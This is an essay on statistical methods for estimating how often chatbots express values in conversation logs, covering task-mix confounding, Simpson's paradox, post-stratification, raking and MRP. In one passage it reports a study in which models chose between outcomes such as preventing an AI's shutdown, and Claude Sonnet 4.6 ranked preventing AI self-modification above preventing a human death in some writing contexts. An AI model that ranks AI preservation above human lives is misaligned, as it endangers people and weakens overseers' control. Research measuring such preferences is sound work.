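Among the public corpora in the table, only *sharetrawl* was still adding conversations in September 2026. It is the natural place to look for replies from recent models, but it contains only what people chose to share, and who shares may change from month to month. A researcher could use WildChat to test a method on a broad range of requests, then apply the method to *sharetrawl* one snapshot at a time. Some records, such as ShareChat's Claude records, include only the product's name. The date then narrows down which version wrote the reply but often can't identify it, because companies offer several models at once.

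## Separating the model's values from the mix of tasks

Two models can express particular values at different rates on the same day because people use them for different tasks. A request for relationship advice gives a model a reason to mention healthy boundaries, but a request for a sorting function does not. A ranking of the values a model expresses most often therefore depends partly on what people asked for.

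### Values that come with particular tasks

*Values in the Wild* measured how closely values in chatbot logs follow tasks. Huang and colleagues used a main sample of 308,210 subjective conversations and drew separate samples of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus conversations from 27 February to 6 March 2025. The table shows the percentage of subjective conversations in which each selected value appeared.

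| Value | Main sample | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Professionalism | 22.9 | 21.5 | 16.3 |
| Transparency | 17.4 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Clarity | 16.6 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Thoroughness | 14.3 | 14.2 | 7.2 |
| Efficiency | 6.6 | 8.0 | not in top ten |
| Technical excellence | 6.1 | 7.0 | not in top ten |
| Authenticity | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

In the main sample, the five most common values make up nearly 24% of all value mentions, while three-quarters of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04% of the time. The researchers grouped the values into five families. Practical values account for 31.4% of mentions, epistemic values (which concern knowledge and reasoning) for 22.2%, social values for 21.4%, protective values for 13.9% and personal values for 11.1%. This order fits a product that people use heavily for work. If the same model answered a helpline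 for the bereaved, social values would probably be the most common.

To link values to tasks, Huang and colleagues built a table with a row for each value and a column for each task. In each cell they compared the observed count O with E, the count one would expect if the value and the task were unrelated. E is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. They then calculated the adjusted residual,

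(O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q)),

where p and q are the value's and the task's shares of the grand total. They treated a residual above 4.33 as significant, a high threshold that allows for testing 3,307 values at once.

In a hypothetical table of 100,000 value mentions, 1,000 come from relationship advice and 200 are "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about 2 mentions would be in both groups. If 40 mentions are in both, the standardized residual is about 27.

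In the real data, the model tends to express "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" when giving relationship advice, "human agency" when discussing technology ethics, and "intellectual humility" when discussing AI consciousness. When asked for beauty marketing, it tends to express "safety first" and "ethical marketing", which it would have little occasion to express elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues also use the residuals to compare the strength of these links, judging the one between "historical accuracy" and controversial historical events (24.55) to be stronger than the one between "creative collaboration" and science fiction (20.73). But a residual grows with the amount of data as well as with the strength of the link. Ten times as many mentions in the same proportions would raise the residual in the invented table from 27 to about 85. A common value that occurs twice as often as expected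 can also have as large a residual as a rare one that occurs twenty times as often as expected. Residuals are good evidence that a link exists, but the rate within each task is a better guide to its strength.

The study gives within-task rates for two kinds of task, creative writing and software development. In software conversations, technical excellence has a rate of 5.9%, which appears to be a share of value mentions because the within-task rates are generally far below the per-conversation rates. Across all tasks, technical excellence appears in 6.1% of conversations. Conversations average about four value mentions each, so this is about 1.5% of mentions, and technical excellence is roughly four times as prominent in software work as across all tasks.

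Even the values that Huang and colleagues found most stable vary a good deal from task to task. For each value, they divided the standard deviation of its frequency across tasks by the mean, which gave 1.23 for transparency, 1.30 for helpfulness and 1.42 for thoroughness. A value that appeared in 30% of conversations for one task and in none for two others would score 1.41. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the study distinguishes 6,745 tasks at its finest level and many of those must contain few conversations.

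### How the subjectivity filter changes a comparison

The filter that removes factual conversations kept 43.1% of 3.7 Sonnet's traffic and 62.1% of 3 Opus's. The difference probably comes from what people used Opus for. Opus's most common task was writing academic papers and other scholarly content (17.2%), followed by creative writing (15.3%).

The filter keeps a different share of each model's conversations, so the ranking of two models can depend on whether percentages are taken over subjective conversations or all conversations. Among subjective conversations, 3.7 Sonnet expresses professionalism more often than Opus, at 21.5% against 16.3%. If the discarded conversations contained no professionalism at all, the rates across all conversations would be 0.431 × 21.5% = 9.3% for Sonnet and 0.621 × 16.3% = 10.1% for Opus, which would put Opus ahead. That assumption is extreme, since a labeller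 would surely find professionalism in some factual replies. But nobody labelled those replies, so the order across all conversations is unknown.

The filter also changes which conversations a task name covers. Its instructions classify debugging a function as mostly objective and choosing an application's architecture as mostly subjective. After filtering, a rate for "software development" therefore describes mainly design discussions. An analyst who kept every coding request could get a quite different rate for the same task.

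### How task mixes differ between sources

Published task mixes differ partly because people use services differently and researchers sort requests differently. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 conversations from the original WildChat. In the opening turns of English conversations, assisting or creative writing made up 61.9%, analysis or explaining decisions 13.6%, coding 6.7%, factual information 6.3% and mathematical reasoning 6.1%. With no more than 1,000 conversations, the margin of error for the writing share is at least 3 percentage points. Hicke and Tomlinson, who used different categories and the later extension of WildChat, put programming at 13% to 15% in the groups they compared, about twice the coding share Zhao and colleagues found.

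The largest of these categories, "writing", is too broad for studying values. It includes both cover letters, which call for professionalism, and vampire romances, which call for imagination. Two corpora could each be 60% "writing" and still differ greatly in the values they call for.

Ma and colleagues classified their Australian WildChat conversations with the scheme from OpenAI's own research so that the categories would match when they compared the results with the worldwide Signals figures. OpenAI defines "doing" as requesting an output or a task, "asking" as seeking information, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting either. The table gives percentages, with gaps in percentage points.

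| | Australian WildChat | Signals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 61.1 | 37.3 | +23.8 |
| Doing | 74.8 | 39.8 | +35.0 |
| Asking | 13.9 | 42.1 | −28.2 |
| Expressing | 11.3 | 18.1 | −6.8 |
| Writing | 33.2 | 28.1 | +5.1 |
| Practical guidance | 14.7 | 28.8 | −14.0 |
| Self-expression | 16.7 | 7.5 | +9.2 |

Gaps this large affect how often a model appears to express a value. If a model expressed caution in 20% of practical-guidance conversations and 2% of all others, its overall rate would be 4.6% with the Australian mix and 7.2% with the Signals mix.

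The Australian sample's larger share of work conversations explains only part of the gap in "doing". According to OpenAI, people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. If the ratio is between two and three, giving the Signals data the Australian share of work would raise "doing" from 39.8% to between 47% and 51%, still far below the Australian 74.8%. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences within work and non-work conversations, and weighting by work status alone would not remove it.

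Ma and colleagues suggest that the figures may reflect local patterns of use, but caution that the two sources are not a controlled comparison. They also labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other places and found work shares of 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. All four exceed the worldwide Signals figure, which suggests that the difference comes mainly from WildChat having attracted work-related requests in many countries. The comparison is also between shares of conversations and shares of messages.

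The gaps also depend on the dates compared. The Australian writing share would be 0.9 points too low when measured against the Signals figure for July 2024, and 11.8 points too high when measured against the figure for September 2026.

Self-expression, which covers chitchat, role play and personal reflection, mostly made up less than 10% of the Australian mix of tasks in 2023 and 2024 but reached 60.07% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues think people may have found more personal uses as they got to know the chatbot. Scripts, such as the gaming-group template from the late spikes in traffic, could also explain the rise, since the Australian conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat average only 1.05 turns. Counting repeated openings in the 2025 conversations would help decide between the two explanations.

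### When overall rates reverse the order of two models

When two models are used for different mixes of tasks, one can express a value more often than the other in every task but less often overall. The table illustrates this with two tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Value rate in advice | 40% | 35% |
| Value rate in coding | 5% | 4% |
| Advice as a share of conversations | 20% | 70% |
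| Overall value rate | 12% | 25.7% |
| Value rate with an equal mix | 22.5% | 19.5% |

Model A's overall rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, and model B's is 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 4% = 25.7%. Model B's rate is more than twice as high only because its users ask for advice much more often. If each model's conversations were split evenly between the two tasks, model A's rate would be 3 percentage points higher than model B's.

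Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) traces it to a 1951 paper by Simpson, though Pearson had hinted at it in 1899 and Yule in 1903. The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 30.35% of women and 44.52% of men got in, according to *Explaining the "Why"* (2026). The gap largely disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

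Splitting results can also reveal a change that an average hides. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. The combined results showed no such effect, but separating the test questions by context showed that bias concerning physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had become significantly worse in ambiguous situations.

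An equal mix is one case of standardisation, which reweights every model's conversations to the same task shares. In the example, A leads under any mix the analyst chooses, but the size of its lead ranges from 1 point if every conversation is about coding to 5 points if every one asks for advice.

The choice of common mix can also change which model has the higher rate. If B's coding rate were 8%, B would lead whenever advice made up less than 37.5% of the mix, and A would lead above that. Such reversals are frequent in tests of ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5% of pairs swapped places between science questions and questions about art and sports. When models' value rates reverse between tasks, an analyst should publish the rate for each task, since a single standardised figure would hide the reversal.

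Standardising usually makes an estimate less precise, because it gives more weight to tasks with little data. With 1,000 independent conversations per model, A would have only 200 about advice, and its 3-point lead under the equal mix would have a 95% interval of about −1 to 7 points. With 10,000 per model, the interval would be about 1.7 to 4.3 points.

Reweighting doesn't remove differences between requests within a category. For example, A's users may want advice about mortgages and B's about breakups. An analyst can test for this by splitting the category further and checking whether the standardised gap changes. If the gap keeps shrinking with each finer split, some of the remaining gap may also come from differences in tasks.

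### Claude 3 Opus on matched tasks

Real logs contain a pattern similar to the invented reversal. Besides naming values, Huang and colleagues labelled how Claude responded to the values each user expressed. "Strong support" means Claude enthusiastically built on them, and "strong resistance" means it opposed them or refused the request. The researchers then matched creative writing and software development across their three samples. The table gives percentages of conversations.

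| | Main sample | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 28.2 | 28.4 | 43.8 |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| Strong support, software | 12.5 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

They conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" than the Sonnet models even for similar tasks. Its rate of strong support fits that conclusion in creative writing but not in software, where Opus has the lowest rate. Opus shows strong resistance more than three times as often as the main sample overall, but less often in both matched tasks.

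The comparison covers only two of the study's 30 broad tasks, so it doesn't prove a case of Simpson's paradox. Opus's extra resistance must come from its other conversations, either because more of them contain requests that any Claude model would resist or because Opus resists those requests more readily. The reversal in creative writing is also uncertain. Opus had roughly 1,400 creative writing conversations, so its 7.9% resistance rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which is almost as large as the difference from the main sample. Its 0.0% rate for software may only mean there were too few cases to report.

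Nobody outside Anthropic can fill in the missing tasks. Even the researchers could relate only two attributes at a time under the privacy system, so comparing values by both task and model required a separate analysis of each model's sample. Developers could make such comparisons much easier by publishing a table that lists the rate of each value and the number of conversations for each model and broad task.

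### Is task dependence part of a model's values?

One objection to standardising is that it hides real differences in how a model responds to different situations. A model that is gentle with a grieving user and blunt about a software bug may be doing what its developer intends, and an average of the two describes neither reply. On this view, a model's values consist of how it responds to each kind of situation. Huang and colleagues give more weight to values common to many contexts, such as helpfulness and clarity, which they suggest may guide Claude somewhat as stable values guide people.

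Logs can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the question, because the two nearly always change together. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and changed only the task. They had five models choose one option from each pair, either for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, or with no stated purpose. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

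In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30.

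In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money and preventing an AI's shutdown. Their overall ranking of the outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The implied exchange rate between two outcomes also varied, and for the median pair the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog and for none in the other contexts.

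These results partly support the objection. The options were the same each time, so the task changed how the models chose between them, not just which subjects came up. Leaving out the context did not provide a neutral baseline, because without a stated purpose all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across the contexts. Using an equal mix of tasks is also a choice that an analyst has to justify.

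But the experiments don't show that values in ordinary conversations change as much. In a forced choice, even a slight preference can change the answer. The 37% counts detectable differences, so more repetitions would raise it even if the models behaved as before. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely in five contexts and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The ranking of the models changed with the context, but the median difference in scores was only 0.3 percentage points. The experiments also don't show whether a context changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants.

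The right figure therefore depends on the question. In the invented example, people who use model B do encounter the value more often, and 25.7% correctly describes their experience. The standardised rates show which model expresses the value more when both receive the same mix of requests. To predict how either model will behave in a new product, an analyst needs its rate for each task, weighted by the product's real mix of tasks.

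### When adjusting for users' values removes the effect

Users' values are a harder problem than tasks. Anthropic's 2026 study controlled for them so that differences in how people asked would not be mistaken for differences in Claude. Controlling for values makes sense when people bring them to the conversation. If one model attracts users who open by demanding unrestricted violence, its replies will express harm prevention more often for that reason alone.

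Users' values and the model's are closely linked. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude expressed professionalism in 69.1% of the conversations in which the user did, compared with 22.9% of all subjective conversations. The task may explain part of this link, since writing a job application gives both the user and the model reason to value professionalism. Claude may also be mirroring the user. When users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one 20.1% of the time if it supported them and 1.2% of the time if it strongly resisted them.

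The model can also influence the values a user expresses. Huang and colleagues usually assume that the user's values came first, but their labels cover whole conversations and don't record who expressed a value first. If users express a value because of something the model wrote, adjusting for that value can remove the difference the analyst wants to measure.

Suppose two models receive the same opening messages. Model C usually asks how the person is feeling, and 60% of its users then write openly about their emotions. Model D suggests practical steps right away, and only 20% of its users open up. Later in the conversation, both models express empathy to 50% of users who open up and 10% of those who don't. The share of all users who receive empathy is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% for C and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% for D.

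The 16-point difference disappears when we compare users who expressed the same values, because both models have identical rates within each group. Yet C's opening question caused that difference. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, explains that adjusting for a variable that carries an effect leaves only the part of the effect that does not pass through that variable. Here the whole effect passes through the values users expressed, so adjusting for them removes all of it.

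The adjustment can also make two models look different when they behave the same. Suppose half of each model's users are in serious distress. With model C, 80% of the distressed users and 40% of the others open up. Model D does less to invite this, so the figures are 35% and 5%. Distressed people then make up 67% of the users who open up to C and 87.5% of those who open up to D. Among users who open up, suppose both models express empathy to 60% of the distressed and 30% of the others. The overall rate in this group is then 50% for C and 56% for D, so D looks more empathetic even though both models treat distressed users alike and other users alike.

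Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare only the patients who survived a treatment. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, a treatment that saves more weak patients leaves a weaker group of survivors, so comparing survivors can make the treatment look worse than it is. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) notes that a single adjustment can both remove a real effect and add a false one.

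An analyst can avoid most of this by labelling the user's values from the opening message alone, which the user wrote before seeing any reply. The task can be labelled the same way, because a question from the model may turn a request for a budget into a conversation about a marriage. Opening messages contain less information than whole conversations, so the labels will miss some differences between users. But the model's replies can't affect the labels unless the user is continuing an earlier conversation or already knows how the model tends to respond.

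That last exception also affects the task mix. If people ask model B about their breakups because it has responded kindly before, B's high share of advice requests partly results from its values. Standardising the mix then compares how the models answer the same requests, but leaves out B's effect on what people are willing to ask.

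## Reweighting the sample to a known population

An analyst can use post-stratification to estimate how often a model expresses a value in real use. This method reweights a sample so that each group has the same share as in the target population.

In a hypothetical example, a corpus contains 5,000 conversations, each labelled as one of three tasks, and a developer publishes the share of its own traffic that each task makes up.

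| | Writing | Advice | Technical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 3,100 | 700 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Share of the sample | 62% | 14% | 24% | 100% |
| Share of the target population | 30% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Conversations with the value | 310 | 210 | 24 | 544 |
| Value rate | 10% | 30% | 2% | 10.9% |
| Weight | 0.48 | 3.57 | 0.83 | |

### Post-stratification step by step

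Weighting on a variable removes bias only if the variable is related both to a conversation's chance of being in the corpus and to the value. Task meets both conditions here, because the sample has too few advice conversations and the value is common in them. If the sample also had too few conversations typed on phones, but the value were equally common on phones and laptops, weighting by device would make the estimate noisier without reducing its bias. Analysts should choose the variables before seeing how each one changes the rate, or they may pick the combination that gives the answer they hoped for.

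The analyst needs each group's share of the population and must label the corpus with the same categories those shares use. For example, if the developer counts a birthday message as writing, the analyst must too.

With sₜ as a group's share of the sample and wₜ its share of the target, each conversation in the group gets the weight gₜ = wₜ/sₜ. An advice conversation counts 0.50/0.14 = 3.57 times and a writing conversation 0.48 times. The weighted rate is

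Σ wₜ·vₜ = 0.30 × 10% + 0.50 × 30% + 0.20 × 2% = 18.4%,

compared with 10.9% before weighting.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ²,

summed over all conversations, which gives about 2,380. Dividing 5,000 by this gives the design effect, about 2.1.

This approximation uses only the weights, so it gives the same answer for every value. The standard error for one particular value, treating conversations as independent, is

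√( Σ wₜ²·vₜ(1 − vₜ)/nₜ ),

where nₜ is the number of conversations in the group. Here it is 0.88 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 16.7% to 20.1%. A random sample of about 1,900 conversations from the target would do as well. The approximation was too optimistic because the conversations with the largest weights are also those in which the label varies most. The 700 advice conversations contribute 96% of the variance.

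Analysts often trim large weights to stop a few conversations from dominating. Capping the advice weight at 2.5 would raise the approximate effective sample size to 3,040 and cut the standard error by about a seventh of a point, to 0.74 points, but it would also lower the estimate to 16.4%, adding 2 points of bias. Trimming makes more sense when a handful of conversations in a tiny group have weights of 50 or 100. Analysts who trim should report both the cap and the untrimmed estimate.

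An analyst with a large corpus can avoid most of the loss of precision by choosing which conversations to label. If the corpus contains a million conversations and the budget covers 5,000 value labels, the analyst can label 1,500 writing, 2,500 advice and 1,000 technical conversations. This sample already matches the target mix, so it needs no weights, and the standard error falls to 0.52 points. The advice conversations still come from the same corpus, so any bias in them remains.

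### Raking to several sets of totals

Post-stratification on two variables, such as topic and language, requires the population share of every combination, for example advice conversations in Spanish. Developers often publish only separate totals for each variable. Raking works with these separate totals. It adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats until the weighted sample matches all of them.

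Suppose the developer in the example also reports that 45% of its conversations are in English. In the sample, 64% are, including 560 of the 700 advice conversations. The value appears in 27.5% of the English advice conversations and 40% of those in other languages, while its rate doesn't vary by language in writing or technical conversations.

| Step | English | Advice | Estimated value rate |
|---|---|---|---|
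| Unweighted sample | 64% | 14% | 10.9% |
| Match tasks | 71% | 50% | 18.4% |
| Match languages | 45% | 44% | 18.4% |
| Match tasks again | 46% | 50% | 19.8% |
| After further rounds | 45% | 50% | 19.9% |

Adjusting the weights to match the population's task totals made the language mix less accurate, because it gave more weight to advice conversations, which are mostly in English in this sample. After a few rounds of adjusting for task and language in turn, both sets of totals matched the population's. Each final weight is a task factor multiplied by a language factor, and the design effect rose from 2.1 to about 2.9.

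Raking keeps the sample's association between task and language, so the odds of English in advice remain 2.7 times the odds in writing. It doesn't show how task and language combine in the target. After raking, 44% of the advice is in languages other than English. If the true figure were 70%, the value rate would be 21.5%, even with the same task and language totals. Post-stratification is better when the full cross-tabulation is available and no group is too small. Raking is the natural choice when only separate totals exist or when the full table would have many nearly empty cells.

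### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

If the analyst knows each conversation's probability πᵢ of entering the sample, the weight is 1/πᵢ and the estimated rate is

Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the conversation has the label. A conversation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection represents 1,000 conversations.

This method suits samples that someone designed. In a medical example from *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* (2026), researchers had records for 10,132 women and checked 726 charts in detail, chosen at random within 33 groups. They knew how many records each group contained and how many they had drawn from it, so they could calculate the weights exactly. Anthropic could do the same for its 2026 language study, and Microsoft could for the users that Hicke and Tomlinson sampled by number of active days. Outsiders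 would need the developer to publish the selection probabilities.

WildChat's users found the service themselves, so their selection probabilities are unknown. An analyst could estimate them by pooling the corpus with a random sample of the target population and training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives a conversation a probability p of coming from the corpus, its weight is proportional to (1 − p)/p. If the pool has equal numbers of conversations from each source and task is the only variable, an advice conversation has p = 0.14/(0.14 + 0.50) = 0.22, which gives the same weight of 3.57 as before. The advantage of this method is that the classifier can use many variables at once, including message length and wording.

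*RAILS* (2025) combines the two approaches to weight data from volunteers in All of Us, an American health research programme. It estimates weights from people's characteristics, then rakes them to known population totals. This is rarely possible for a corpus of chatbot logs, because the method needs individual records from the target population, and developers publish totals instead.

The closest use of such weights on chatbot logs is in Kireyev's comparison of refused and answered conversations. Kireyev kept the estimated probabilities of a refusal between 0.02 and 0.98, so no inverse probability could exceed 50. To enter the main analysis, a sample needed an effective size of at least 100 among refused conversations, as well as enough refusals and a narrow enough interval. Of 19 samples, 13 qualified. The Llama-2-13B-chat sample didn't, because the model's refusals were so predictable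 that there were too few comparable answers. Weighting to a population likewise can't make up for kinds of conversation that almost never enter the corpus.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Adding variables soon leaves very few conversations in each group. Three tasks, 20 languages and five models make 300 cells, or about 17 conversations per cell in a corpus of 5,000, and many cells would be empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses similar cells to estimate the value rate in each one. A simple version is

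logit(v_c) = α + a(task) + b(language) + d(model),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the rate between 0 and 100%. The model treats the language effects as draws from a common distribution, and does the same for the other variables. The final estimate is Σ w_c·v̂_c, the predicted rate in each cell times that cell's share of the target.

For a small cell, the prediction is roughly

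λ × (the cell's own rate) + (1 − λ) × (the rate in similar cells), with λ = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of conversations in the cell, and k is the variance of the label within cells divided by the variance of the true rates between cells. Suppose k is 16, and three of the four advice conversations in Hindi have the value. Then λ is 0.2. If similar cells average 30%, the model predicts 39% for Hindi advice instead of 75%. With 400 conversations, λ would be 0.96, and the prediction would be close to the cell's own rate.

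MRP works best when there are many groups and a full population table, but it needs a separate regression model for each value, whereas one set of raked weights works for all 339 values on Anthropic's list. It also pulls estimates for unusual small cells towards the average, so it may hide a real peculiarity in how a chatbot answers in a rare language.

### What surveys show about weighting

Pollsters have tested these methods on online opt-in samples, whose members chose to take part, much as WildChat's users did. The Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared raking, matching and propensity weighting, and checked the results against 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, on subjects such as civic engagement, technology use and personal finances.

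The Pew report found that adding political variables such as party affiliation to basic demographics reduced bias more than replacing raking with a more elaborate method. The average bias was 8.4 percentage points without weights, but no procedure brought it below 6, so about 70% of it remained. The report also cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often made little difference and sometimes increased the bias. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys* (2019) found that weighting reduced errors by 24% for Pew's data and 10% for Google's.

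*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a response to the Pew report, agrees with most of it but argues that complex methods are useful because they let analysts adjust for more variables. That fits the Pew result, since a method like MRP adds little when there are few variables to adjust for.

In the best-known success, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) adjusted for a long list of variables in a poll of Xbox users about the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The poll ran daily for the last 45 days of the campaign. *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, by one of the researchers, reports that it also collected basic demographic information. The researchers applied MRP to 176,256 combinations of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and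 previous vote, using population shares from the 2008 exit poll. Their adjusted estimates agreed with those of leading forecasters.

The Xbox study could use party and previous vote, which predict a person's next vote very well, so selection could cause little bias within each group. Most studies of values lack such strong predictors. A detailed task label might do a similar job for a value such as "healthy boundaries", which mostly comes up in relationship advice. But honesty can come up almost anywhere, so the Pew result is probably a better guide to how well reweighting would work for it.

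*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) shows how much the choice of population matters. Zou, of the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. There is no official count of such users by age and education, so Zou estimated the numbers from adoption rates that Pew publishes separately for age and for education. Zou combined the two sets of rates using the same repeated adjustment as raking, then multiplied the results by census counts.

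| Weighting scheme | Design effect | ChatGPT is the main assistant | Gemini is the main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| AI users, by age and education | 1.13 | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Same, plus industry | 1.54 | 58.0% | 25.2% |
| Same, plus inferred income and employment | 2.24 | 55.5% | 27.3% |
| All US adults | 3.20 | 52.0% | 30.5% |

Weighting to all adults, many of whom don't use AI, gave older and less educated respondents too much influence. It changed the estimates more than any other choice and left an effective sample of about 620. The first three rows agree closely, which is reassuring about the arithmetic but doesn't show that the estimates are right. Everyone in the survey belonged to the same online panel, so none of the schemes would correct for differences between panel members and other AI users of the same age and education.

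### Population shares for chatbot logs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have weighted a public chatbot log to a known population in order to estimate how a model behaves. Ma and colleagues came close when they compared Australian WildChat and Signals. They didn't calculate weights, but they published shares detailed enough to work out some of them.

| Type of request | Share of Australian WildChat | Share of Signals | Weight |
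|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, not for work | 3.0% | 19.6% | 6.5 |
| Practical guidance, for work | 11.7% | 9.2% | 0.8 |
| Writing, not for work | 9.8% | 13.3% | 1.4 |
| Writing, for work | 23.4% | 14.8% | 0.6 |
| Self-expression, not for work | 15.8% | 6.9% | 0.4 |

Weighting by topic alone would give every request for practical guidance a weight of 2.0, even though the sample has far too few personal requests and slightly too many work requests. About 1,140 personal requests for guidance would have to represent a fifth of the target population.

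Some of that gap may come from labelling. Practical guidance is work-related 80% of the time in the Australian data, compared with about 32% in Signals. OpenAI's prompt covers messages that are likely to be part of "work/employment", while Ma and colleagues say their category also includes academic and productivity-oriented activity. If their classifier followed the broader description, it would count homework as work, and the weight of 6.5 would be too high. Ma and colleagues relied on OpenAI's earlier validation of the prompts and did none of their own.

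Chatterji and colleagues validated the classifiers in *How People Use ChatGPT* on just 149 WildChat conversations, and human annotators agreed only moderately on the topic (κ = 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

OpenAI's Signals tables count messages, so their task shares are suited to estimating a rate per message. To estimate a rate per conversation, an analyst has to divide each task's share by its average number of user messages per conversation, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the 30%, 50% and 20% in the running example were shares of messages, and that writing, advice and technical conversations averaged 3, 6 and 4 user messages. The shares of conversations would be 43%, 36% and 21%, and the estimated value rate would be 15.4% instead of 18.4%. Lengths do vary by task in the Australian data, where tutoring conversations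 average 3.13 turns and translations 1.35. But the correction requires lengths from the target population, which the Signals tables don't include.

An analyst can avoid the conversion by labelling messages instead of conversations. The OpenAI data dictionary for the first Signals release includes the full classifier prompts, which classify the last user message using the earlier ones as context. The analyst can use these prompts to classify randomly chosen messages in a corpus, and label the value in the reply to each.

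OpenAI adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can learn much about any one message from the tables. For the first release, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month. If users sent tens of billions of messages a month, the formula in the data dictionary gives the noise in each count a standard deviation of at most about 22 messages. Sampling error for a topic with a 30% share is about 145 messages, so the noise hardly matters for that topic. It could matter for a rare topic in a small US state, where the whole count might be a few dozen.

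The first release links topic with work, age group and gendered first names, and links work with intent (asking, doing or expressing). It doesn't link topic with intent, so an analyst who wants to use both has to rake to the topic-by-work and intent-by-work tables. WildChat has no ages or names, so an analyst can reweight it using only the tables about requests. The release also shows how much of each plan's use is for work, but not each plan's share of messages.

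Reweighting by language is harder. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, OpenAI assigns each user a main language and shows how each language's share of users has changed since July 2023. An index like this can show that Uzbek's share of users has grown, but not what share of messages is in Uzbek.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has published topic estimates for individual countries. Where these estimates are available, researchers can compare WildChat conversations from Australia with ChatGPT use in Australia, which would remove one of the mismatches in the table above.

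Signals excludes education products as well as Codex and enterprise accounts, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Weights based on Signals therefore can't make WildChat represent university accounts. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Download data and methodology*, identify the October 2026 release as version 3.0 and allow anyone to adapt the data with attribution. The version number belongs with any weighted estimate, since OpenAI has revised the data for earlier months.

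Anthropic's Economic Index counts conversations or sessions, so it is a more direct match for estimating a rate per conversation. But it sorts many requests by occupational task, and an analyst would have to label the corpus the same way. Its shares describe Claude users, many of whom use it for coding, so they would be a poor target for a corpus meant to represent ChatGPT users.

An estimate for all chatbots would also need each product's share of use, which a single company's logs can't provide. In Zou's survey, Claude is the main assistant for 7% of users but for 33% of those who use AI for coding, so the shares would have to differ by task. These figures reflect which assistant people say they mainly use, so an analyst would still need to know how many messages they send.

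Donated histories contain full conversations but usually don't provide population shares. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers, without balancing the sample by age, gender, education or place. It includes users whom other sources miss, but weighting WildChat to match it would replace one self-selected group with another. The study reports that WildChat overestimates programming four- to sevenfold relative to a broader sample, but technical help is only slightly more common in Ma and colleagues' Australian data than in Signals. A weight for programming could therefore range from about one-seventh to nearly one, depending on the part of WildChat, the comparison sample and the classifier.

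### How weighting fails

When a whole group is missing from the corpus, an analyst can only put limits on the overall rate. Suppose 10% of the target population's requests are for images, the corpus has none, and the other 90% have a value rate of 18.4%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 16.6% to 26.6%. The analyst can report that range or limit the claim to text requests. MRP would produce a single number, but its estimate for image requests would be a guess based on other tasks.

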